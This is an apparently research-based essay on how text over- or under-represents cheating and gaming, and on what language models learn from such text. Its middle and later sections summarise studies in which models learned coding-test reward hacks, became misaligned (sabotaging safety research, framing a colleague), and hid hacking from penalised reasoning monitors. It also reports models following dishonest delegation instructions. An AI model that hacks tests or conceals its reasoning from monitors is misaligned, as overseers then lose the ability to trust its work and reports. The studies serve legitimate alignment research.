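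The 49% depends heavily on the search terms, since half of the searches asked to buy work or find a writing service. When the search named only a type of assignment, with or without a subject, 20% of the results were essay mills. Adding the word "help" raised the share to 50%.

The best estimate of how many students buy and submit assignments is 7.9%, from an Australian study, *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating* (Curtis, McNeill and colleagues, 2022). Ordinary surveys in Australia had suggested about 2%. Curtis and colleagues surveyed 4,098 students and gave some of them an incentive to tell the truth, which made them 2.46 times as likely to admit submitting ghost-written work. The 7.9% estimate also includes a further correction.

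The share of assignments that are bought must be much smaller than the share of students who buy them. If each of these students bought one assignment out of 30, about 0.3% of all assignments would be bought. By comparison, essay mills take up 20% of the results even for a neutral search, although a search result is an offer to cheat, not a record of cheating.

The counts of cheating material, 1,192 websites and 137 videos, came from very different searches and are not directly comparable. Still, there appears to be more material for the rarer kind of cheating, probably because of money. Essay mills placed 3,247 of the 5,586 paid adverts in the Google results, even though Google's policy prohibited such adverts.

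Essay mills have also paid for videos. In *YouTube deletes cheating videos after BBC investigation* (2018), the BBC reported that YouTube had removed thousands of videos promoting essay-writing services after journalists sent it more than 850 examples. One company had sponsored videos on popular channels, including two about slime that appealed to young children. The number of such videos depends on marketing budgets and on how strictly a platform enforces its rules, so thousands can disappear in a week without any change in students' behavior.

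### Knowing how and being inclined

A guide can teach readers a method, and it can also make them more willing to use it. A teacher who watches cheating videos to catch cheats learns the methods without becoming more inclined to cheat. Reading that everyone cheats may make a student more inclined to do it, even if the text doesn't explain how.

As a simple model,

chance of gaming = chance of knowing a method × chance of using it if known.

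Suppose a guide raises the share of people who know a method for beating a check from 5% to 30%, but only 1% of those who know the method use it. Gaming rises from 0.05% to 0.3%, which would be hard to notice. If a new bonus scheme then leads 80% of those who know the method to use it, gaming reaches 24% with the guide, compared with 4% without it. Most of the guide's effect therefore appears only once there is a reward for using the method.

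Seitz and colleagues classed 32% of comments on cheating videos as positive and 17% as negative, with the rest neutral or irrelevant. Some viewers reported using a method successfully, and others tried to justify cheating. In the later collection, many people objected to proctoring software as invasive, so other viewers find a reason to evade it as well as a method.

None of this shows that the videos made anyone more willing to cheat, because people who look for such videos are often inclined to cheat already. A language model is pretrained on whatever guides the corpus contains, not on guides it sought out, so an experimenter can add guides to the training text and compare the model before and after.

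### What a model learns from written procedures

Guides are a kind of procedural text, which explains or shows how to do something. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports that such text shapes how models reason. The researchers examined which pretraining documents had most influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

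The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer became. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the penalty for predicting the document badly, and f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) is how the penalty changes with each parameter. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the training penalty, estimates how the parameters would move if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying that movement by ∇f(θ) estimates the change in the answer's log-probability.

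For each model, they scored how much 5 million documents influenced its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematical questions often worked through similar problems with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating slopes on 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and on all 20 in the larger one.

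A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure rather than a list of answers. By analogy, a guide to one automated check could help a model with another check of the same kind. But documents generally did not have similar influence across different types of mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that a guide to cheating in exams would help a model get past a software test.

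Ruis and colleagues could score only a small sample of the pretraining text, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They also covered only simple mathematics. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Later work has trained models directly on procedures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extracted 351,000 procedures from 980,000 tutorial pages in a web corpus. Reinforcement learning on these procedures raised three models' scores for writing usable instructions by more than 10 points. Memorization seems to explain little of this gain, since heavily contaminating a model's training data with the test material added only 3 points. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on abstract algorithmic data first makes later pretraining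 more effective, though such data is much less like a written guide.

### Documents that describe reward hacks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) tested guides to gaming more directly. The researchers further trained a pretrained Anthropic model on a mix of documents, about 1% of which were synthetic documents describing ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems. The model then learned to use those hacks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded them.

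The model became more inclined to pursue aims its developers did not intend (more misaligned) after it learned to hack, but not from the documents alone. It also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although its training had rewarded only hacking on coding tasks. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

Knowing a hack matters in reinforcement learning because training can strengthen only what the model tries. If a model attempts a hack once in 1,000 tries, then 100,000 tries will include about 100 attempts that training could reward.

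Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, which taught the models how to hack but barely made them more inclined to do so. After training, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. But when nothing in the prompt described or hinted at the hacks, the trained models used them very rarely, and the original models never did.

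Both Olmo models learned to hack reliably once hacking earned a reward. Neither GPT-OSS model did, although both learned when the prompt also described the hacks. Reading about a hack was therefore not always enough for a model to learn to use it. The misalignment that followed was also inconsistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but most scores on the other tests were much lower.

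Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models. Dilution may explain the difference, because Golechha and colleagues trained on the synthetic documents without mixing in ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) notes that the original experiment avoided an initial rise in misalignment only with a particular set of documents at the 1% level.

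Jose and Stastny ran their own version on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of synthetic documents in the mix | About 1% | 100% | 50% |
| Misalignment before any reward for hacking | No rise | Rose in two of four models | Rose on one of the tests |
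| Hacking once rewarded | Learned | Learned by two of four models | Learned faster than without the documents |

Jose and Stastny also tried other dilutions, which did not reduce the initial misalignment, so dilution may not be the whole explanation, although their documents approved of hacking as well as describing it. They attribute the faster learning to both knowledge of hacking and approval of it, but their experiment doesn't separate their effects.

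Their model described reward hacking more favorably after being given the documents. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. What a model says about gaming may therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it. A later section covers documents claiming that a particular model is prone to hacking.

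The documents in these experiments, like the stories about well-behaved AIs, were far more concentrated than similar text in an ordinary corpus, so scattered guides would probably teach a model less about any particular hack. But training can start rewarding a hack that the model attempts only occasionally, so even a rare guide could matter if it describes a check that the model later encounters.

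## Rules, warnings and moral condemnation

Rules and warnings often describe gaming to forbid it. A code of conduct forbids employees to claim for meals they never ate, an honor code forbids students to hand in bought essays, and a compliance course may explain how a false invoice works in as much detail as a guide to faking one would. Editorials and sermons condemn cheating more generally. These texts all add to s, the documents that show gaming without recording a particular act. But disapproval also prevents some documents from being written, because it gives people who have gamed a check a reason to keep quiet about it.

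### Why disapproval can silence people more than it deters them

Like guides, rules don't multiply with the acts they concern, but confessions do come from real acts. People who game a check usually know that they did it, so they could write about it even if nobody caught them. Let a be the average number of documents per act in which people admit to their own gaming. With a detection probability of d and k documents per detected case,

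g = dk + a.

In the routine box-ticking example, dk is 0.001. If one in 100 people who signed a checklist without looking mentioned it on a forum, a would be 0.01, ten times as large.

Suppose a person who games has a probability d of being exposed, and exposure brings a loss F in fines, work or reputation. The expected loss from gaming is then dF. Admitting it under one's own name makes exposure certain, which adds (1 − d)F. If stronger disapproval doubles F, the expected loss from gaming rises by dF and the extra loss from admitting it rises by (1 − d)F. The deterrent to admitting therefore grows (1 − d)/d times as much as the deterrent to gaming. This ratio is about 2 for fraud at large American companies, where d is about one-third, and 49 for box-ticking, where d is one in 50.

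This calculation leaves out guilt, which can stop people from gaming even when they are sure nobody will find out. It also leaves out anonymity, which makes confessing less risky. Still, it fits how readily hybrid workers admit to coffee badging, which few people consider serious, and how reluctant students were to admit to buying essays until researchers gave them an incentive to tell the truth.

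Disapproval can therefore change who writes about gaming without changing the text rate. The invented figures below compare a workplace that tolerates signing checklists without looking with one that condemns it. In each, workers sign 10,000 checklists, 1,000 of them without looking.

| Documents | Tolerated | Condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by people who did it | 20 | 1 |
| Rules and warnings against it | 5 | 24 |
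| Reports of detected cases | 1 | 1 |
| Documents about honest checks | 450 | 450 |
| Text rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |

In the second workplace, nearly everything written about the practice comes from people who oppose it. If the condemnation also halved the gaming, the frequency of gaming in text would fall only to about 5%, because the rules and warnings would remain.

### What a prohibition reveals about behavior

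Historians have long disagreed about whether repeated laws show that people disobeyed them. Sumptuary laws, which limited what people could wear according to their rank, are a standard example. England had them from the 14th century until 1604, and governments elsewhere in Europe also issued them repeatedly. On one reading, rulers would not have kept repeating a law that people obeyed.

On the other reading, rulers had many other reasons to repeat laws. A new king might confirm his predecessor's laws, people who couldn't read needed to hear them again, and a list of forbidden fabrics went out of date when fashions changed. A ruler might also issue a law mainly to declare what a proper social order looked like.

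Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise:

odds of disobedience after seeing repetition = odds before × (chance of repeating a disobeyed law / chance of repeating an obeyed law).

Suppose someone initially puts the probability that a law was widely disobeyed at 50%. If rulers repeated 80% of the laws that people disobeyed and 10% of those that people obeyed, learning that the law was repeated should raise that probability to 89%. If they repeated 60% of the obeyed laws, it should rise only to 57%. The argument therefore depends on how often rulers repeated laws that people obeyed, and examples of people breaking repeated laws don't show that.

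The same reasoning applies to modern rules. A compliance course that every employee takes each January is almost no evidence of gaming, because the company would repeat it anyway. An oddly specific rule is better evidence, because few managers would think to write "do not sign Friday's checklist on Monday" unless somebody had done it. But one instance would be enough to prompt the rule, so the rule is evidence that the gaming happened, not of how often it happened.

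### The signs at Petrified Forest

Some warnings also state that the forbidden conduct is common. Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to read on signs that 14 tons of fossilized wood were stolen each year, mostly a small piece at a time. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested whether such signs increase theft. Taking the wood is open rule-breaking, not gaming, but people who condemn gaming often likewise claim that it is widespread.

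Cialdini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of norms. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and it influences others by suggesting what is sensible in the situation. An injunctive norm is what people commonly approve or disapprove of, and it influences others through the prospect of praise or blame. The two can influence people in opposite directions. Someone who warns that tax cheating is rampant expresses disapproval but also tells readers that many people cheat.

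The experiment ran on weekends over five weeks and covered 2,655 visitors. The researchers placed 20 marked pieces of petrified wood along each of three paths and put a sign at the start of the path. After two hours they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. They rotated four signs so that each appeared equally often at each place and time of day. The pictures on the signs matched the words. The sign asking people not to remove wood, for example, showed a visitor stealing a piece, with a red circle and bar over his hand.

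| Message on the sign | Norm | Pieces placed | Pieces taken | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | Descriptive | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |

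The number of pieces taken is calculated from the percentages, and the last sign has fewer pieces because of a rainstorm. Theft was almost five times as common with the sign saying that many visitors had taken wood as with the sign asking people not to take it. Cialdini and colleagues think the negative wording strengthened both messages because people pay more attention to negative information, so the request conveyed more disapproval and the statement about past visitors gave a stronger impression that theft is common.

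The evidence is weaker than it looks, because visitors took only 55 pieces in total. The 7.92% rate is significantly higher than the combined rate of 4.00% for the other three signs, but not significantly higher than the 5.00% for the sign saying that most people had left the wood (p = 0.17). The tests also treat each piece as independent, so if one family took several pieces, the uncertainty is larger than the p-values indicate.

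The published comparison also had no condition without a sign, so it shows that one warning worked better than another, but not that the worse one increased theft. Visitors might have taken even more wood with no sign.

The park's administrators kept their signs after the researchers told them about the results. Visitors had told rangers that hearing about a large theft problem would make them less likely to steal.

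### Later tests of the same idea

A similar experiment among giant sequoias did include a condition with no added sign. In *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking*, Winter (2006) found that people hiked off-trail less when a sign asked them not to than with any other sign or no added sign. Of the four signs, the negatively worded one about what other visitors did was associated with the most off-trail hiking. This supports the pattern at Petrified Forest, though Winter cautions that the most effective sign may work only shortly after people read it.

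The results for cheating are less encouraging. In Dimant et al. (2020), *Framing Effects in Nudging Honesty*, participants thought of a number, rolled a digital die and earned a bonus if they reported that the two matched. Nobody could check what number they had thought of. If the die has six sides, honest players should report a match about one time in six, so a higher rate across a group reveals cheating without identifying who cheated. Before playing, some participants read a true statement about what earlier players had done or approved of, worded either positively or negatively. None of the four versions changed how much people cheated. The study was large and preregistered, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

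*The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19* found that signs telling people how they could prevent theft worked, whereas Cialdini and colleagues, in their Petrified Forest experiment, had the most success with signs telling people not to steal. The paper suggests that the earlier experiment might have found both effects if it had included places with no sign.

These experiments are good evidence that the wording of a warning can affect what people do outdoors, minutes before they could pick up a piece of wood or leave a trail, but weak evidence that writing about how common gaming is makes people game more. Dimant et al. tested behavior much closer to gaming, since participants could satisfy a check with a false report, and found no effect.

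### How much wood visitors were taking

At Petrified Forest, too, repeated warnings gave an exaggerated picture of visitors' behavior. The tonnage on the signs was an estimate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Visitors Abscond With National Park's Petrified Wood*, a senior ranger said officials did not know exactly how much wood people were taking but were sure it was a lot. They had some evidence for this, because in summer rangers were finding 100 pounds of wood a month that visitors had thrown out as they approached signs warning of car searches.

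According to KNAU (2018), an Arizona public radio station, the park's paleontologist and its archivist later checked the story by finding 200 photographs dating back to the 1880s and photographing the same places again. The logs and the fields of wood chips had barely changed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona's Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike*, some of the places people remembered as full of wood were in rock layers that could not have contained any, and paved walkways may have buried some of the "missing" pieces.

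Photographs can't reveal every missing chip, and some visitors did take wood. Smithsonian magazine reports that rangers catch 1% to 2% of visitors doing so. An earlier field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition and about 1.4% with a sign, a signed pledge or a uniformed volunteer. With roughly a million visitors a year, 1% to 2% is 10,000 to 20,000 people. The statements that "many past visitors have removed the petrified wood" and that "the vast majority" have left it were therefore both true. Someone who read only the first could easily have guessed a rate ten times too high.

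The Journal also describes hundreds of people who mailed stolen wood back to the park with letters of apology, many of them afraid of a supposed curse. One wrote that the pieces "weigh like a ton of bricks on my conscience". Suppose that 10,000 people a year took wood and that 1,000 such letters arrived over 30 years. There would be one letter for every 300 thieves, and all of the letters would come from people who regretted the theft, because those who never thought about it again had no reason to write.

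The park displayed the letters on a "wall of shame", which led some visitors to steal wood just so they could mail it back and see their own letter there. Staff have since removed most of the letters, along with the signs about rampant theft. The park now thanks visitors for "doing the right thing", CBS News' *On The Trail* reports.

### Training a model on documents with warnings attached

A warning about gaming may not stop a language model from learning the behavior. Researchers have found that models fine-tuned on documents marked as false can still treat their claims as true, an effect called negation neglect.

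In a small, informal experiment in 2026, a researcher looked for the same effect with reward hacking. The researcher took the synthetic documents that Golechha and colleagues had used to teach models how to hack coding tests, and had another model add warnings to the beginning and end of each document that its contents were false. One group of models trained on the original documents, another on the versions with warnings, and a comparison group on neither. All three groups then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed tests. They all started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

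The warnings did not stop the models from learning the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models from both document groups mentioned the specific hacks far more often than the original model did. During reinforcement learning, the two groups also hacked at similar rates, though the rates varied from run to run. The comparison models did not learn to hack.

Each group had only two runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warnings. The difference from the comparison group is also hard to interpret, because its models spent most of their training learning to write short reasoning in the required format and so had less opportunity to discover a hack.

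The models also settled on different hacks from the ones in the documents. The documents described how to make every comparison come out as equal, or how to end a program before its tests ran. The models mostly wrote a table of the expected answers. The documents may have made hacking in general more likely, but not just by supplying the method.

The researcher also measured misalignment before any reward for hacking, as an average score across several tests. The original model scored 0.023. With two random seeds each, models trained on the plain documents scored 0.062 and 0.142, and those trained on the documents with warnings scored 0.147 and 0.073. The ranges overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that the warnings made misalignment better or worse. Documents with similar warnings about unrelated subjects produced scores of 0.032 and 0.043, which suggests that the subject of reward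 hacking caused the rise, not the warnings.

These warnings labeled the documents false. They contained no argument that hacking was wrong, unlike an editorial or an honor code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about denial than about moral condemnation. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good conduct worked much better when the AI in them reasoned about its values, so a warning that includes reasons might have more effect than the label "false".

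### When a penalty falls on the admission

Training can also penalize a model for admitting to gaming. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for misconduct, either themselves or with another program. This reasoning is the closest a model comes to a first-person account of how it got its result. If training penalizes mentions of a hack, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by no longer mentioning it.

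Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
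|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked hacking by counting words in the reasoning would have concluded that it fell by more than half, but the solutions showed more signs of hacking.

The 61% fall was in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of hacks that the model discussed openly. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and 126 times in the same number of tasks at the end, a 26% increase. The number of hacks it mentioned would then have fallen only 10%, from about 89 to about 80. Most of the drop in terminology must therefore have had another cause. The model may have used fewer of these terms per hack, or it may have stopped writing about hacks that it considered and rejected.

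In a comparable run where the system applying the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused the additional hacking, since a model can discover more hacks as training continues whether or not its reasoning is penalized.

The result matches the calculation about people, in which a penalty does more to silence people than to deter them from gaming when those who keep quiet are likely to escape notice. However, the model learned to keep quiet from training on its own output, not from text by people who kept quiet. Text that people wrote under threat of punishment might teach a similar silence, but Google's run did not test that.

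*Gemini 4 Argon*, an article by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning. It also quotes a line in which Argon rejects the idea of hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on the grounds that this would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This is only one anecdote, and the reason Argon gave may not be what stopped it. But the model mentioned hacking while deciding against it, and penalizing such mentions would discourage this kind of reasoning along with admissions of hacking.

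## Whether language models reproduce the frequencies in their text

A language model that predicted text perfectly would produce gaming after a given opening as often as it follows that opening in the text. How much this matters depends on whether someone asks the model to estimate, predict or act. For example, someone can ask a model to estimate how many employees in 100 pad their expense claims. They can give it the start of a story about an employee with a pile of receipts, or a description of an experiment, and ask it to predict what happens next. Or they can have it act by filling in a claim form itself.

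The frequency of gaming in text matters most directly when a model predicts what comes next in a text. When a model estimates how common gaming is, it is also predicting text, but of a different kind. After a question such as "what share of employees pad their expenses?", the corpus mostly contains survey results, official figures and guesses. A model could therefore predict cheating in nearly every story about expenses and still answer that 10% of employees cheat.

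*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models questions such as how many times in 100 similar situations they would take a given action, and concluded that what models say about themselves is generic. A model's estimate of how often it would game is therefore weak evidence of how often it does.

### Early models and rare events

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murdering and breathing on three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used American statistics to work out how often people do various things in a lifetime. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores for each verb with the real frequencies. Their measure of the mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

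D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) is the real share of action x and q(x) is the share that the model or the corpus gives it. A perfect match scores zero.

All three language models were further from reality than simple phrase counts from the web. The counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models gave some probability to every action, including those the counts missed, and were more accurate for blinking and eating. But they overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying, even compared with the corpus, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is ___" was "killed".

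This test measures which word a model predicts will come next, rather than how common it estimates an event to be. Somebody who writes "the person is" usually has something to report, so "killed" may be a reasonable prediction even if the model would correctly estimate that most people are alive. Shwartz and Choi note that such scores are not frequencies, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

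### The color of bananas

Colors allow a cleaner test because people can say what color things usually are. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had online workers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. People agree that bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. Writers also mention color less when it is obvious. Objects with one typical color had a color word in about 6 of every 100 mentions, compared with 20 for objects such as cars that can be any color.

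The models' color judgments matched the text more closely than they matched the human ratings. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to properties such as shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better. As an example of how text can mislead, they note that blue is the most common color for a penguin on Wikipedia, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

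However, all of these models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave much larger ones the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with the name of each object in turn. Some models also saw five solved examples first. The table shows how often each source picked the right color for objects with only one typical color.

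| Source of the answer | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts from Google's books | 43.9% | – |
| RoBERTa (335 million parameters) | 42.9% | – |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 53.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 71.2% | 82.3% |

Across all 521 objects, the largest PaLM model, given five examples, reached 64.9%, compared with 36.3% for the phrase counts. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the correlation of its answers with the human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while their correlation with the phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

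The five examples added 28 points for the largest PaLM model on single-color objects. They can't have taught the model the colors of hundreds of other objects, so it must already have had much of this information. The examples probably showed it that the prompt called for a typical color and not one that a writer would bother to mention. A model's answer about how common gaming is may therefore depend on how clearly the question asks for a real frequency.

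### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Gaming is more like an unusual event than an impossible one. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova et al., 2022) tested whether models give a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. When the less plausible sentence described an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher, five models chose correctly 93% to 98% of the time. When it described an unlikely event, such as a boy tutoring a nanny, they chose correctly 74% to 84% of the time, while human ratings were correct 95% of the time. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did not close the gap.

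A worker can sign a safety checklist without looking at the equipment, so a model has to judge how likely this is, which is harder than judging whether it is possible. Ranking honest checks as more common than dishonest ones isn't enough, because that ranking is correct whether the dishonest share is 2% or 40%.

### How a model can correct for the bias

Besides describing individual events, a corpus contains sentences that state a frequency directly, such as "most bananas are yellow" or "2% of claimants commit fraud". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what words such as "most" imply, since writers are unlikely to use them with an unusual color.

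Other sentences reveal what their writer expected. "Surprisingly, nobody had altered the figures" describes honest conduct but presupposes that altering them was normal there. Gordon and Van Durme proposed using such disappointed expectations to infer what usually happens. When Shwartz and Choi tried this with early models, the models usually got worse at choosing between likely and unlikely outcomes, partly because they handled negation badly. One rated it plausible that a cook had run out of onions "yet, for some reason" his eyes did not water. Current models interpret such sentences much better, but a presupposition still indicates only roughly whether a behavior is common and doesn't give its rate.

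Surveys and official statistics can give a rate. Suppose 60% of the passages in a corpus that answer the question "what share of benefit claimants commit fraud?" give the official figure of 2%, and the other 40% give the public's guess of 25%. A model that reproduces these frequencies will answer 2% six times in ten and 25% four times in ten, for an average of 11.2%. The share of newspaper articles that mention fraud doesn't affect this average. Later training could teach the model to prefer the official figure.

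But statistics also have a reporting bias. A survey in which 44% of workers admit to coffee badging makes a better headline than one in which 4% do, so the higher figure will probably appear in more documents. When the model uses statistics to correct for the excess of scandals in its text, it is therefore relying on figures that are probably skewed upward.

A larger corpus helps much less when nobody writes the fact down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tested whether models trained on images and captions could do the kinds of reasoning that captions leave out, such as counting and judging position. Open models scored 54 points below people on average, and neither larger models nor captions translated from other languages solved the problem. Instructing people to write down what they would normally omit did help. For gaming, the equivalent would be commissioning random audits and publishing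 all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

### Results on newer models

Recent studies still find that frequency in text affects what models get wrong. In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters put their hidden representations into words, and the study compared their color errors with how unevenly the colors appeared in training text. A one-standard-deviation increase in this imbalance multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 5.7 to 9.3. However, the imbalance predicted poorly which answers would be biased, scoring 0.58 to 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judging whether one statement follows from another also made more mistakes when word frequencies favored the wrong answer.

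News articles can mislead a model even when it receives them along with the question. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that more news made models' forecasts less accurate. One of its prompts included the statement that coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen", a correction that readers of scandal stories also have to make.

The closest parallel to gaming that has been studied is press freedom, because the news tends to report violations of it rather than its ordinary exercise. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli et al., 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the expert scores in the World Press Freedom Index. All six models rated press freedom too low, by 6 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek underrated 71% of countries and ChatGPT 97%. The models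 underrated the freest countries the most.

Loaiza and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training text makes free countries look worse than they are because journalists there can publish criticism of their own governments, while censors elsewhere suppress it. If so, a model might also overestimate gaming in places with active auditors and reporters, and underestimate it where nobody looks. But a model that avoided high scores would also underrate the freest countries most. Coverage alone also doesn't easily explain why five of the six models gave relatively generous scores to the country where their developer is based.

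Models also differ from each other. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured how optimistic models are about outcomes such as whether somebody will keep up an exercise routine. On health habits, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet were 30 percentage points apart. Leading models are presumably trained on much of the same web text, so a gap this large is probably due in part to their later training. The gap was smallest for academic subjects such as exams and admissions, possibly because the training text makes those rates easier to estimate.

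### Why gaming is harder than colors

Nobody can check the rate of doping by looking, the way people can check the color of a banana and mostly agree. A corpus could contain figures from 0.5% to 44% for the 2011 World Championships in Athletics alone, so a model could repeat any of them accurately and still be wrong by a large factor.

Differing definitions also make reported rates disagree. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes student cheating as a spectrum from unauthorized collaboration to impersonation. A survey that counts any help from a friend will produce a much higher rate than one that counts only bought essays, and both rates may appear in headlines as "cheating". A model could also easily repeat the share of people who cheat as if it were the share of occasions on which people cheat.

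People's guesses about others may raise a model's estimate of how common gaming is. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes research comparing beliefs about dishonesty with actual behavior. If people often write these beliefs down, a model that learned the typical opinion perfectly would overestimate gaming too.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models can predict a group's judgment of what is appropriate better than individual people can. But knowing that nearly everyone disapproves of falsifying a safety record, for example, isn't enough to work out how many people do it.

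### Die-roll experiments

The rate of gaming is easier to measure in laboratory experiments. In a typical die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid the number they report, for example in dollars. A false report games the payment rule, because the number is supposed to reflect the roll. Researchers can detect lying only in the group's results, as in the experiment by Dimant et al.

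Honest participants would earn $3.50 on average, and participants who all reported a six would earn $6. If a share s of them always report a six and the rest are honest, the average report m is

m = 3.5(1 − s) + 6s, so s = (m − 3.5) / 2.5.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In their working paper, they conclude that "people lie surprisingly little". Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the dollar version, this would mean an average of about $4.13 and s = 25%. A sixth of that 25% would really have rolled a six, so about 21% of all reports would be false. If some people told smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a four, it would take more liars to produce the same average.

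Lying in the die-roll task has some connection to gaming elsewhere. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites research in which people who lied about their rolls were also more likely to dodge fares or miss work without a reason.

Even in the laboratory, however, there is no single human rate for a model to reproduce, because small changes in the set-up alter the rate a lot. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* puts the share of honest reports at about 95% when people do the task themselves. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a different experiment on over-reporting, only 51.7% of participants were honest. When a machine checked the reports, 9.7% of participants exaggerated as much as possible if they knew its rules, compared with 47.4% if they did not.

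Researchers have also had models do the task on someone else's behalf. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed fully dishonest instructions 58% to 98% of the time, compared with 25% to 40% for people. These are older models, and the result mostly measures obedience, so it doesn't show the models' estimates of how often people cheat.

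No published study appears to have tested whether a model can predict what people report in die-roll tasks.

### Models that predict human choices

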